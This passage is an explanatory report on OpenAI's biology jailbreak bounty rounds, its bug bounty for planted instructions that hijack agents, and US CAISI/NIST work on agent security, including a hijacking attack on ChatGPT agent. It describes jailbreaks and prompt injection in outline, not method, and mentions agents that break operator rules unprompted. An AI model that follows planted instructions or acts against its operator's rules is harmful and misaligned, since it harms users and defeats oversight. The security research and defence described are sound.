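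OpenAI could publish this much without helping attackers. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, but did not reveal how they worked.

The rules changed in later rounds:

| Start | Product | Challenge | Had to avoid triggering moderation? | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 biology and chemistry questions | Not stated | $25,000 |
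| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 biology and chemistry questions | Yes | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex | 5 biology questions | Yes | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, then later models | A set biosafety challenge | Not stated | $50,000 |

The most important change in the second round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), was that contestants had to get the answers "without prompting moderation", which apparently means without setting off the systems that flag dangerous content. The rules for ChatGPT agent had no such condition, so a contestant might have won with an attack that triggered many warnings.

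The new condition is a better test of OpenAI's argument that warnings would lead it to ban attackers before they could do serious harm. But it also makes the main prize harder to win, and it excludes jailbreaks that trigger a warning but could still be dangerous if OpenAI reacts too slowly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) then cut the number of questions from ten to five, which made the challenge easier if the questions were equally hard. For example, if a prompt had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would have an 11% chance of working on all ten but a 33% chance of working on all five. In practice, a prompt that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, so the difference would be smaller. This round also dropped the prize for using several prompts.

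In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contest into a continuous private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). A continuous programme suits the problem better because OpenAI updates its products often and someone may discover a new jailbreak at any time. OpenAI may have raised the reward because it had received too few good entries, or because it considered a jailbreak of a more capable model more dangerous. The new reward is well above FAR.AI's minimum estimate of $14,000 for jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol, so a skilled researcher might find the attempt worthwhile.

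### Reports about hijacked agents

Outside researchers also reported faults in ChatGPT's connected features, some of them during the two-week campaign for GPT-5 that produced 47 findings. The biological contest covered only jailbreaks, not faults of this kind.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of planted instructions that make an agent take a harmful action or leak a user's sensitive information. The products listed in scope include ChatGPT agent. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which remain in OpenAI's private programmes.

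An attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This threshold excludes reports of one-off mistakes that OpenAI's staff could not reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that criminals would find worthwhile. An attack that worked a third of the time would not qualify, even though it could harm many users if enough agents read the hostile page. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent worked about 50% of the time, so it would have been a borderline case.

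OpenAI runs a separate Security Bug Bounty for conventional software flaws. CAISI's attack would have belonged partly in each programme. OpenAI has arranged for the two teams to pass reports to each other, but someone who found only one of CAISI's two flaws might have had trouble convincing either team that it mattered.

### What CAISI did next

OpenAI called the July work a preliminary step into testing agents. CAISI kept working on agent security in 2026, but its public notices do not describe this work as a result of the ChatGPT agent findings.

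In January, CAISI asked companies, academics and security researchers how to make agents more secure. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* focuses on risks that arise when software acts on a model's output. These include planted instructions, models tampered with during training, and models that do harm without any attacker. CAISI also asked how to limit and monitor what an agent can access. It accepted comments until 9 March and planned to use them for voluntary guidelines and its own research.

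CAISI's request mentions ordinary software flaws but emphasizes problems specific to AI. This sensibly avoids repeating existing security advice, but the attack on ChatGPT agent needed both kinds of weakness. CAISI does leave room for such cases by asking where existing cybersecurity methods might fall short for agents. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* adds that CAISI had learned from its earlier hijacking experiments to adapt its tests to weaknesses that might not yet be known.

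In February, CAISI launched a wider programme on standards for agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, one of the programme's three priorities is research on agent security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. This is relevant to the July attack, in which websites could have mistaken the attacker for the user.

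CAISI then extended its testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements announced on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them.

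By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many examined the security of a finished product, as the work on ChatGPT agent did, and many may have measured models' capabilities instead. Before the release of GPT-5.5, for instance, CAISI tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. OpenAI published that result too, in its system card.

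In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing agents. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices deal mainly with agents that break their operator's rules without anyone telling them to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that their definition of this behavior excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so the attack on ChatGPT agent would not have counted.

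Some of the advice would help against hijacking anyway. The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible, running them on single-use computers and letting them connect only to approved addresses. ChatGPT agent's browser kept its cookies between sessions, so an attacker who hijacked one session might also have been able to use logins from earlier ones.
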